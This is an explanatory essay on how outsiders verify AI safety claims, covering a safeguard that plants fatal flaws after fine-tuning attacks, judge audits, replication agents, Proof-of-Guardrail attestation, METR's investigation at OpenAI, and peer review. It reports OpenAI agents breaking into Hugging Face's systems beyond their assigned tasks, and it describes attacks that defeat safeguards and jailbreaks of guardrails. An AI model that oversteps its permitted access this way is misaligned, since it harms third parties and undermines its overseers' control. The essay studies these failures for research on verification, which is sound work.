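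He tested the principle with a harmless marker word in place of faulty instructions. Models trained under the simulated attack produced the marker about 0.5% of the time before a real attack and almost 100% of the time after one. Models that learned the same marker without the simulation produced it 78% of the time before the attack and 0.1% of the time after it. This is a good experiment for outsiders to repeat because it has a matched control group and needs no dangerous material.

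For the full safeguard, Russinovich registered four main criteria:

- After the attack, at least 40% of answers to dangerous requests must contain a fatal flaw, meaning one that makes the procedure fail without a layperson knowing why.
- Before the attack, the model must refuse at least 85% of dangerous requests.
- Refusals of harmless requests may rise by at most 10 percentage points.
- The score on a test of school mathematics may fall by at most 2 points.

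He also required each attack to remove the refusals before he assessed the safeguard. If an attack failed, he searched for a stronger one and did not count the failure as evidence that the safeguard worked.

Seven of the eight models passed, with fatal flaws in 51% to 90% of answers. The smallest, Qwen3.5-9B, had them in only 20% of answers, compared with 14% without the safeguard, and Russinovich reported it as a failure. Without a fixed threshold, he could have presented that increase as a modest success.

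The 40% threshold was a poor choice for another model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. After an attack, this model gave fatally flawed answers 45% of the time even without the safeguard, so it would have met the threshold anyway. The safeguard raised this rate by 27 percentage points on the prompts used to choose the final version of the model, and by about 14 points on 100 prompts not used elsewhere in the project. A threshold for the increase would have been more informative than one for the total.

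Registered rules still leave room for choice. Russinovich trained each model in rounds, then selected the version that gave flawed answers most often while staying within the limit on refusals of harmless requests. For Qwen3.5-122B, the fourth round exceeded the limit by raising these refusals 11.8 points, so he chose the third, which raised them 8.5 points. The 95% confidence interval for the third round's increase is 5.9 to 11.1 points, so the true increase may be above the limit. To check whether he had selected lucky results, he tested the chosen versions once on prompts he had set aside, and most of the results were close to the earlier ones.

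The limit on refusals also did not account for wrong answers to harmless users. On ordinary questions about laboratory protocols, the unattacked gpt-oss-20b gave a specific wrong value about 5 percentage points more often with the safeguard than without it. Russinovich reports this himself, but none of the four criteria covered it.

He writes that the rules had "dated amendments" and that registration did not make the protocol immutable. Amendments are often sensible, because long projects run into unforeseen problems. But the paper doesn't list them, so readers cannot tell which rules changed or what he had already seen when he changed them. A public log of each old rule, new rule, date and reason would let readers check both.

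Russinovich then attacked the safeguard with full knowledge of how it works. One attack combined the most common values from 64 answers to the same question. It recovered a complete working procedure for 2 of 24 requests on Qwen3-14B, but for 15 of 24 on Qwen3.5-27B, a model that had passed. In another attack, fine-tuning the attacked Qwen3-14B on answers from a different uncensored model reduced its share of flawed answers from 83% to 30%. The pass marks therefore apply to single answers given to someone with no other source of information, and a determined attacker could do considerably better.

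### Checking the judge shrinks the effect

The largest correction to the results came from checking the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which Russinovich had used to decide whether each answer contained a fatal flaw. He gave a specialist 140 of the answers to label without seeing the judge's verdicts. The specialist could not decide on 39. Of the remaining answers that the judge had called flawed, the specialist agreed on about 86%, but the specialist also found fatal flaws in 40% of the answers that the judge had passed.

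Errors of this kind exaggerate the benefit of the safeguard, because an unprotected model gives more of the answers that the judge passes. If *J* is the share of answers that the judge calls flawed, the corrected share is roughly

0.857*J* + 0.404(1 − *J*).

For Qwen3-14B, the judge found flaws in 89.9% of answers with the safeguard and 18.6% without it, a difference of 71 percentage points. The formula changes these figures to about 81% and 49%, a difference of 32 points. Russinovich likewise concludes that, on the models he audited, the estimated gains fall to roughly half but remain positive.

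The formula assumes that the judge makes the same errors with protected and unprotected models, which is doubtful. Among the answers that the specialist called flawed, the judge had missed 17 of 22 from unprotected models but only 6 of 39 from protected ones. The true gain could therefore be even smaller. In a separate blinded comparison of paired answers from Qwen3-14B, the specialist's verdicts on the two answers differed in 28 pairs and favoured the safeguard in 22 of them. This is evidence of a real effect, but it was no longer statistically significant when Russinovich counted only answers the specialist had not seen before.

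Human checking overturned another result. The attack that combines 64 answers is a fair test only if it can recover at least half the procedures from an unprotected model. Qwen3.5-122B met this condition according to the automated judge, but when people re-examined the verdicts, the recovery rates were 29% and 38% on two sets of answers. Russinovich therefore downgraded that model's result to exploratory.

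These corrections changed the size of the claim without any new training or attacks. They took one specialist's time, which makes them worthwhile for anyone who relies on an automated judge. But a single specialist can be wrong, and Russinovich organised the audit himself. An independent team can recompute his statistics from the published verdicts and retrain a model with his code, but it cannot repeat the original runs exactly because he withheld the protected models and the dangerous training data.

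### AI systems that replicate papers

Replication takes researchers' time and rarely earns them much credit, so an AI system that did it cheaply would be valuable. In August 2026, Falck, Sabri and colleagues at the company Inherent presented one called Faraday in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*. In Faraday, a language model with 27 billion parameters plans the work and delegates coding to a much larger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

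The agent was trained and tested on 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers. In each task, it receives a paper with one results figure blacked out and has one hour on one-seventh of a high-end processor to produce the figure by running experiments. Many of the original experiments were much bigger, so the agent often has to design a smaller version that still tests the paper's claim.

Another AI system then scores the attempt from 0 to 1 on five criteria: how closely the figure resembles the original, whether the result supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, how well the agent used its computing time, and whether the agent was honest. This judge can read and rerun the agent's code. To check the scores, the researchers collected 117 rankings from 20 people who had PhDs or were studying for them, and they report that the judge agrees with human assessments.

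Faraday did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of machine-learning tasks like those in its training, and on 60% of tasks from AI papers in other sciences. These figures are win rates rather than success rates, since a poor replication can still win if the other models' replications are worse. On the tasks from other sciences, Faraday's average score was 6% better than Claude's and 8% better than GPT-5.5's.

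The design also makes it hard to know how Faraday would treat a false claim. The judge sees the original figure and gives marks for resembling it, so an agent that correctly found a different result could lose marks. The papers are famous and the agent has internet access, so it may know what the missing figure should show. The judge also gives marks for honesty and sound experiments, which counters the incentive to match the original. But a tester who wants to use such an agent on safety claims should first try it on a mixture of sound results and results known to be wrong.

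Failures to replicate sound papers matter most here, because they show how often the agent causes a failed replication. Falck and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which leading agents were proficient at the engineering but struggled with many scientific aspects of replication. A paper always leaves out some details, and an agent that guesses one of them wrongly may fail to replicate a true result.

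Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of 100 published safety claims are true, and that an agent replicates 70% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. It will report 60 successes, of which 56 are true claims. It will also report 40 failures, of which 24 are true claims. A success therefore raises the chance that a claim is true from 80% to 93%, while a failure lowers it only to 60%.

Developers should therefore treat a failed replication by an agent as a reason for a person to investigate, and publish the agent's code so the original authors can check it for mistakes. Cheap replication is more immediately useful for extending a result than for refuting one. For example, an agent could rerun LeanGuard's tests on models other than Qwen, or repeat an attack with fifty random seeds where the developers used three. People would still have to check the work, which is not cheap. Falck and colleagues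 paid their experts £150 per task to rank three or six attempts.

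## Verifying a mechanism that runs on someone else's servers

Most of the tests described so far need a copy of the mechanism, but a company that runs a guardrail on its own servers can keep the only copy. It could publish one guardrail and run another, or run none, and its users would see only the replies. If a harmful reply gets through, users cannot tell whether the published guardrail missed it or the company had switched the guardrail off to save money.

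Government testers have the same difficulty. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of requests, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the problem and that outside testing it arranged confirmed this. But the institute could not properly test the final configuration, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's claim that the fix works.

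### How Proof-of-Guardrail works

Attestation is cryptographic evidence that a particular program ran on a particular machine. Proof-of-Guardrail, which Jin proposed in March 2026, uses attestation to show that a reply came from an agent running under a particular public guardrail. The agent itself can stay secret. Suppose a shop claims to use such a guardrail on its chatbot. The proof works like this:

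1. The shop puts the guardrail inside a wrapper, a program that handles everything entering and leaving the chatbot. The wrapper's code is public too.
2. A cloud provider's computer loads the wrapper into an enclave, an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The hardware computes a measurement *m* of the wrapper, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
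3. The wrapper then loads the shop's private chatbot, which is not part of the measurement.
4. A customer sends a message *x*. The chatbot runs under the guardrail's control, and the wrapper returns a reply *r*.
5. The hardware signs a document containing *m* and a fingerprint of the conversation, *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*).
6. The customer's software checks the signature against the cloud provider's published certificate. It computes the measurement of the public wrapper and compares it with *m*, then computes the fingerprint of the message and reply and compares it with *d*.

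If the shop had deleted a rule from the guardrail, *m* would not match, and if it had edited the reply afterwards, *d* would not match. Jin tested both kinds of tampering, changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials and the reply in 100. In another 100 trials, Jin changed one byte of the signed document. The check caught every change. These trials show that the system makes the comparisons correctly, but nobody tried to break the hardware or get round the guardrail from inside the enclave.

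Running in the enclave made the guardrails and the agent 25% to 38% slower, depending on the task. Jin gives the average as 34%, although the four published figures average about 30%. A safety check by Meta's Llama Guard 3 took 0.55 seconds instead of 0.42, a difference few people would notice in a chat. A fact check that searches the web took 20 seconds instead of 16. Producing the signed document took another tenth of a second. The enclave also needed a bigger machine, which cost about $140 a month instead of $8.

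### Why a valid proof is not proof of safety

If the guardrail's code is secret, a matching measurement *m* shows a customer only that the same unknown program has run again. The customer also needs the wrapper's code to confirm that the chatbot cannot bypass the guardrail and that *d* really describes the conversation. In Jin's demonstration on Telegram, *d* covered the reply but not the question, so a dishonest developer could take an approved "Yes, that's safe" from one conversation and present it, with a valid proof, in another.

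A dishonest developer can also jailbreak the public guardrail. Jin gives the example of a financial news agent that does this, misleads its readers and still presents a valid proof. Even if the developer is honest, the guardrail will make mistakes. In Jin's tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and an unsafe reply that the guardrail missed would still have a valid proof. Jin therefore warns against advertising proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety, and suggests users insist on guardrails that the research community has tested and recommends.

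The measurement also did not cover Llama Guard 3, which ran outside Jin's enclave. The wrapper sent each text to an outside service and acted on the answer, so the proof covers the request but does not show that the service ran the real Llama Guard. Users must also trust the cloud provider, in this case Amazon, to measure the program correctly and protect the signing key. If the private agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to disable the guardrail. Jin's remedy is to let developers supply only written instructions for the agent, not code.

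Attestation can still be useful for a company that won't publish its guardrail, if the company lets an evaluator whom users trust read the code in private. The evaluator could then publish the code's measurement, and users could confirm that the program answering them is the one the evaluator read. Jin describes earlier work on "attestable audits" that does something similar for models that have passed a safety test.

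### METR's investigation at OpenAI

With private access, a company shows selected outsiders what it does not publish. They can investigate why a system misbehaved, which no measurement of its code could reveal, but everyone else has to trust their account. Their findings can also go out of date, since the company may change a guardrail the day after an evaluator confirms it is running, whereas an attestation can come with every reply.

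METR is a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of that agreement in unusual detail. Two of the three researchers work for METR, and the third works for Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

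Wijk and colleagues had six days on site, and OpenAI set the period they could investigate, from 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such cases. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. METR had recently argued that a full investigation should cover root causes and planned repairs, and had acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

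They received over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They had to request data from OpenAI instead of searching its systems themselves. They also could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own researchers too.

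The original plan was to spend two days on about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search, some of which they already had. To test whether the new set was complete, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The same check would be useful to any evaluator who depends on a company for data.

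Wijk and colleagues established which models took part, how the agents cooperated, and that agents had joined in despite recognising that this was outside their assigned tasks. They are less sure of the details, because they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These reviewers made errors that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them but could not rule it out.

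OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general account of the scope and terms. The private version quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. The report states at the start that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions. Readers still have to take this on trust, but the investigators could not have hidden an important cut without lying.

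### Promises made since September 2026

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". Later that month, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the accord includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices.

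Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR employee-level access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluator, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The blogger thezvi quotes many of their terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will investigate whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

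| | METR at OpenAI, August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo at OpenAI, announced November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Three people for six days | Six METR employees | Six people for four months |
| Access | Data that OpenAI supplied, and conversations with staff | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved staff |
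| Off limits | The main model involved, and direct access to OpenAI's systems | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove non-public information | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly | OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

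OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

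The projects are also narrow. METR's first one covers a single large training run, which OpenAI acknowledges is less than METR had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. As thezvi points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's statement that the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord. That may be true, because those commitments are less than what Altman asked for.

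A company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement, and legislators have proposed firmer rules. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. In California, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems, while AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct. Legislators often rewrite bills, so the text and status of all three may have changed. A legal duty would stop companies from avoiding audits, but if they could still choose and pay their auditors, users would have much the same reasons for doubt as they do now.

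### Four questions about a verifier's independence

1. Who pays the verifier, and what else could it gain or lose? METR took no fee from OpenAI for the August investigation, though it used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic will pay for the work of another evaluator, Accenture, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but it has a commercial relationship to protect. Unpaid evaluators can feel pressure too. Wijk and colleagues admit that some of their decisions during editing and redaction took account of the risk that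 companies would stop inviting outsiders in, although they stand by their conclusions.

2. Who decides what the verifier sees? A verifier that can take its own samples and interview staff privately is much harder to mislead than one that receives a prepared file. It should publish a list of what it asked for and did not get. It should also say whether it examined the version that users receive, which the AI Security Institute could not do with GPT-5.5.

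3. Can the verifier publish bad news without permission? Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Some redactions are reasonable, since a report could reveal trade secrets or help attackers. The verifier should at least be free to say that a redaction weakens its conclusions. Apollo can do this, but it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects to OpenAI having the final say on so much of the investigation. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism.

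4. Can the verifier reject the claim, and what happens if it does? In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One of its objections was that a survey cited in the report provided little evidence about the overall risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access, so the rejection evidently did not end the relationship. But Reuters' account of METR's new terms mentions no power to delay a release. A customer can give a rejection more force by writing into the contract that it will stop using the service, without penalty, if the verifier finds that the guardrail is missing or does not work as claimed.

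## How claims by single authors and small groups are judged

Anthropic and OpenAI can attract outside evaluators because evaluators want to see their models. Someone who builds a guardrail alone usually has to ask strangers to read the work for free, and those strangers now receive many more requests than they can answer.

### Cheap papers and scarce readers

One person with a few chatbot subscriptions can produce a long paper with a formal proof in days. Checking it still takes a specialist several hours, even if a computer verifies the steps, because someone has to decide whether the theorem is new and has any useful implications for safety. If one author writes ten such papers in a month and each takes an afternoon to check, reviewing them all takes about a quarter of a specialist's working time that month.

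The strain shows at arXiv, the free repository where researchers post preprints (papers that a journal may not have reviewed). Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, along with almost 9,000 support tickets in the latter month. AI doesn't explain all of the growth, since submissions had already doubled in the previous eight years. But the AI section grew more than sixfold in the last two years, according to The Insider. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told the outlet that a fairly small share of authors sends many poor papers and takes up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time.

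### Forums and self-checks

A lot of AI safety theory first appears on forums such as LessWrong, whose moderators list rejected posts on a public page with the reasons. One reason is that the author seems to be in an "LLM sycophancy trap", meaning a language model has flattered the author into believing a worthless idea. Another is that a language model wrote the text or contributed heavily to it. Moderators can apply this second rule quickly, but it doesn't test whether the post is right.

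*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, an advice post from 2025 on the same forum, tries to help authors find out for themselves. Its warning signs include a long conversation in which the model confirms a breakthrough, a lack of earlier peer-reviewed work in the area, and words such as "recursive", "quantum" and "coherence". It then recommends three steps:

1. Give the work to a different model from a fresh account, without saying who wrote it. Decide beforehand how much weight the answer will carry, and don't show a bad answer to the first model, which will probably explain it away.
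2. State a specific hypothesis, register what it predicts, and run an experiment that could refute it.
3. Write the shortest version possible, link to the evidence, and politely ask for comments.

The first step takes little effort but is unreliable. One reader tried the suggested prompt on a draft essay the reader described as crank-flavoured, and got "excellent and insightful" from Gemini 2.5 Pro but 2 out of 10 for scientific novelty from Claude Opus 4.1. In another reader's test, GPT-5 Pro ranked a long machine-written text above several well-known essays. When the reader changed the prompt to say that the task was to filter out spam from cranks, the response attributed the text to a crank. Newer models may do better, but the wording of the prompt probably still affects the answer. Authors should therefore look into any specific objections in a model's response and ignore the praise.

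The second step suits experiments better than theorems and, according to a footnote in the post, doesn't quite apply to pure mathematics. One commenter objected that much good science begins without a hypothesis, and would instead ask whether the author knows the state of the field and has worked hard to make the idea useful to other researchers. For a guardrail, that work would include testing it against the same attacks as existing guardrails.

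### arXiv's new rules

arXiv's volunteer moderators decide whether a paper is suitable for the repository, but do not referee it. Between October 2025 and October 2026, arXiv tightened its rules four times.

| Date | Rule | Consequence for a lone author with a safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The computer science section takes review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them | A purely conceptual argument needs peer review first |
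| January 2026 | An institutional email address no longer qualifies a first-time submitter, who now needs an established author's endorsement | An outsider has to find a willing specialist |
| May 2026 | Authors face a one-year ban if their papers contain unchecked AI text with errors | An invented reference could cost a year's access |
| October 2026 | Each person may submit two papers a month, including any that arXiv rejects | Little, unless the author writes in bulk |

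*Attention Authors* (2025) announced the first change, which matters most for AI safety theory because much of that work argues for a position without a new experiment or theorem. According to HKUST Library, moderators previously decided such cases at their discretion. The library also quotes arXiv's explanation that language models had made such papers "fast and easy to write". A paper with a new theorem should be exempt from the rule if moderators agree that the theorem is its main contribution.

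arXiv asks endorsers to check that a paper fits the subject and that its author knows the basic facts of the field, but it doesn't expect them to read the paper in detail or confirm that it is correct. An arXiv listing is therefore not evidence that anyone has checked the proof. The Next Web points out that the one-year ban catches authors who haven't read their own papers but misses fluent papers with plausible false claims.

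The rules are harder on people outside universities. In mathematics, *Math Endorsement* offers automatic endorsement to someone who has claimed a co-authored paper and has an institutional email address. An independent researcher with the same publication still has to find an endorser. *Open Letter* (2026), by an independent researcher, objects to this requirement and proposes a provisional route with review by arXiv itself. The researcher reports that arXiv said it could not make exceptions, even after being asked to accommodate a disability. The proposal is reasonable, but it would return work to the moderators whom the rules are meant to relieve. arXiv describes its October limit as a stopgap, and Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*, reports that the limit has intensified the debate about protecting the scientific literature.

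### Journals and conferences

Most peer-reviewed work on AI safety theory appears at general machine-learning conferences. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR normally send each paper to at least three reviewers and hide the authors' names, so reviewers cannot reject an outsider's paper because its author has no university post. But the reviewers are mostly volunteers with several papers to read in a few weeks, and NeurIPS does not require them to read appendices, where authors often put their proofs. AAAI, another large conference, added a track on AI alignment in 2025. ICML and NeurIPS have tracks for position papers, which give authors a way to meet arXiv's condition.

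A narrow theorem may have a better chance of acceptance at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, whose reviewers judge whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. Authors don't have to show that the result is important. CAV, a conference on formal verification, has a committee that installs authors' software and tries to reproduce their results.

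Reviewing a formally proved guardrail takes expertise in both machine learning and formal verification. A machine-learning reviewer may be unable to read Lean, and a verification specialist may not know how people attack language models. The author should ask the editor for one reviewer from each field, or at least say in the paper what expertise each part needs.

### Lean proofs and prizes

A formal proof seems to offer outsiders a way round these obstacles, since Lean's kernel checks everyone's proofs in the same way. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (2025) noted that amateurs had begun to rely on this and argued that the Lean community was not ready for them. Many of their proofs don't compile. Others assume extra axioms, and he estimated that each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust. He asked for clear guidance to authors, more testing of Comparator, and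 trusted files stating well-known open problems, so that an author and a sceptic would agree from the start on what must be proved. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture seven months later showed why he worried about proofs that exploit faults in Lean.

Trusted statements are easiest to supply for famous problems. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that an ordinary referee would find it very hard to confirm that a Lean theorem matches a lemma in a preprint, even with the author's help. Claims about new safety mechanisms nearly always pose the same difficulty. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, doubted that guidance would reach the people who most need it, because they would believe their flattering language model instead.

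Experts may dismiss even a correct proof. RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* reports on a paper that correctly solved a long-standing problem but explained the solution so poorly that the mathematician Chaim Goodman-Strauss dismissed it as makeshift. Buzzard told the station that human understanding matters as well as correctness. This is a fair complaint in pure mathematics, where a proof that nobody understands gives other mathematicians little to build on. It has less force when the proof is about a guardrail, because users can benefit from a proof they don't understand, provided they understand the theorem.

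Prizes give strangers a reason to check a claim, and a bounty can reward whoever breaks a mechanism or whoever proves a stated theorem. An automatic bounty for proofs is risky because it also rewards anyone who can fool the checker. In 2024, someone on Lean's forum proposed one that would pay out through a blockchain, and other members quickly found ways to cheat it. The Clay Mathematics Institute is more cautious with its million-dollar prizes for famous problems, waiting at least two years after publication for mathematicians to accept the solution.

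A bounty for breaking a guardrail may attract no attempts. If finding a flaw would take two weeks, a $500 prize is unlikely to attract a specialist, and the guardrail's author learns almost nothing when it goes unclaimed. The author should publish the size of the prize, how many people registered to try, and how long they spent.

### What a filter does to the odds

Suppose that 1 claim in 1,000 is right, and that a filter passes 90% of right claims and 5% of wrong ones. Of 100,000 claims, 100 are right and 99,900 are wrong. The filter passes 90 of the right ones and 4,995 of the wrong ones. It sorts about 95% of all claims correctly, but only about 1 in 57 of the claims it passes is right, because so few were right to begin with.

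A second filter helps much more than this might suggest, because passing each filter multiplies the odds that a claim is right by 18 (0.90/0.05), as long as the filters err independently. The table below also assumes that a specialist spends three hours on every claim that survives.

| Filters | Right claims left | Wrong claims left | Share that are right | Specialist hours per right claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
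| None | 100 | 99,900 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| One | 90 | 4,995 | 1 in 57 | 170 |
| Two | 81 | 250 | 1 in 4 | 12 |
| Three | 73 | 12 | 6 in 7 | 3.5 |

These rates are invented, and nobody seems to know the real ones. Even so, the calculation shows why it may be sensible for a specialist to ignore unsolicited claims of breakthroughs. Finding one correct claim by reading everything would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work.

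The assumption that the filters are independent is doubtful. If a forum moderator and a conference reviewer both react mainly to fluent writing, a wrong claim that gets past the moderator will probably get past the reviewer too. If the second filter passes half of the wrong claims that survived the first, 81 right claims and about 2,500 wrong ones remain, so only about 1 in 32 is right. It is better to combine filters that test different things, such as a proof checker, a person who reads the definitions and an attacker who runs the code.

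### Whether filters reject sound outsiders

Critics object that people who screen claims judge them by credentials and style because these are quicker to assess than content. This puts outsiders at a disadvantage. If each of two screenings passes 90% of insiders' correct claims but only 30% of outsiders', 81% of insiders' correct claims pass both, compared with 9% of outsiders'. The screeners may never notice, because they seldom learn what became of the claims they rejected. Style has also become a worse guide to quality now that language models can make any argument look like a professional paper.

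Two cases from mathematics give some idea of how reputation affects a reading. In early 1984 Louis de Branges, a professor at Purdue University, circulated a book-length manuscript with a proof of the Bieberbach conjecture, which had been open since 1916. The conjecture concerns functions of the form

f(z) = z + a₂z² + a₃z³ + …

that never take the same value twice inside the unit disc of the complex plane. It says that the size of aₙ is at most *n*. De Branges had good credentials but a poor record, since he had announced important results before that turned out to be wrong. Many specialists were sceptical and had little wish to work through several hundred pages.

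That spring de Branges visited Leningrad, where a seminar at the Steklov Institute went through the argument with him. Isaak Milin, a member of the seminar, had proposed the stronger conjecture that de Branges used to reach his result. The seminar confirmed the proof within a few months and helped him simplify it. The version published in *Acta Mathematica* the following year is 16 pages long.

Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, got a much faster answer. On 6 August 2010 he sent a group of experts a manuscript of about 100 pages claiming to prove that P ≠ NP, which would mean that computers can quickly check solutions to some problems but cannot quickly find them. The manuscript soon spread online, and mathematicians and computer scientists collected objections on a blog and a public wiki. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had not studied the proof closely, promised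 to add $200,000 to Deolalikar's Clay prize if it was correct. The offer quickly showed others how strongly he doubted it.

One objection was that the argument seemed to apply equally to XORSAT, a problem with a similar structure that computers can solve quickly. If it did, it would prove an easy problem hard, so it had to contain a mistake. On 12 August Neil Immerman, a specialist in the branch of logic Deolalikar had used, described serious flaws in that part of the proof. Within about a week of the first email, few experts expected the proof to survive.

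Rejecting a proof is usually quicker than accepting it, since one fatal error is enough. De Branges needed people to check every step, and he found them by travelling to a group with an interest in the answer. Deolalikar's standing got him an unusually quick reading, but the proof still failed. In both cases experts eventually judged the mathematics and not the author.

Neither case settles the objection, because both men were professional researchers. Rute's experience is more relevant. During his short time as a mathematician, he twice saw complete outsiders solve problems close to his field. Their proofs were unreadable, but mathematicians refereed them and found them correct. Rute thinks the claims were easier to take seriously because the problems were fairly obscure. In all of these cases, somebody read the work. Sound proofs that nobody read leave no record, so the objection is probably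 right to some extent, but nobody can say how often such proofs are overlooked.

### Hostile replication as the default

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes that the field judge claims by trying to break them, whoever made them. One of the paper's eight principles requires at least one independent, hostile replication of any major safety claim. The requirements depend on the stakes. Exploratory work needs only labelled conjectures, a list of uncertainties and disclosure of conflicts of interest. A claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures needs an adversarial test or an independent replication. All eight principles apply to claims used to justify deploying a system.

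As evidence that the field needs this, Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent check of its central claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers that cite one could be as high as 28%, and he classified the papers alone. The measure also misses later checks, such as the outside re-examination of TAR, which came after the first TAR paper. The finding therefore shows that authors rarely arrange an outside check before publishing, but not that such checks rarely happen.

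A separate audit of eight papers scored each principle from 0 to 2. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but his own table gives three of the four groups averages between 0.75 and 1. A score of 1 means strong internal checks but no documented outside check, so the table supports his general point but not his claim that the scores were near zero. He acknowledges that the proposal has not yet been validated as an intervention, and suggests comparing papers that follow the principles with similar papers that don't.

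The main difficulty is cost. Navaie suggests that funders set aside 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets for adversarial verification. Suppose a funder pays for 100 papers that each take a researcher a year, or 1,200 researcher-months in total. The set-aside would buy 60 to 120 researcher-months, enough to check 30 to 60 of the 100 papers if a hostile replication takes two months, or 10 to 20 if it takes six. The funder would also have to find people with the skill to do the replications.

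For higher-stakes claims, Navaie proposes choosing a fixed fraction by lottery for replication. If the chance of selection is 10%, an author who makes ten such claims has a 65% chance that someone will check at least one of them. This is a good compromise, because authors have a reason to be careful with every claim while the funder pays for few replications. It works less well for a claim that people are about to rely on. If a hospital plans to install a guardrail because of one paper, a 10% chance of a check is too low, and the hospital or the seller should pay for a replication.

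A rule that makes authors arrange their own replications would also favour large laboratories. For example, qedra's developer had no funder for an outside review. Navaie recognises the problem and recommends replication grants, shared testing software and free computing time for outside testers. Without such support, the rule could exclude people who lack credentials, even though it is meant to make credentials matter less.

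### How a lone author can earn a reading

In a hypothetical case, a nurse who programs in her spare time has built a guardrail that stops an AI agent from deleting files without permission. In her 60-page first draft, she calls the guardrail a complete solution to agent safety. A specialist who receives the draft will probably read only the title.

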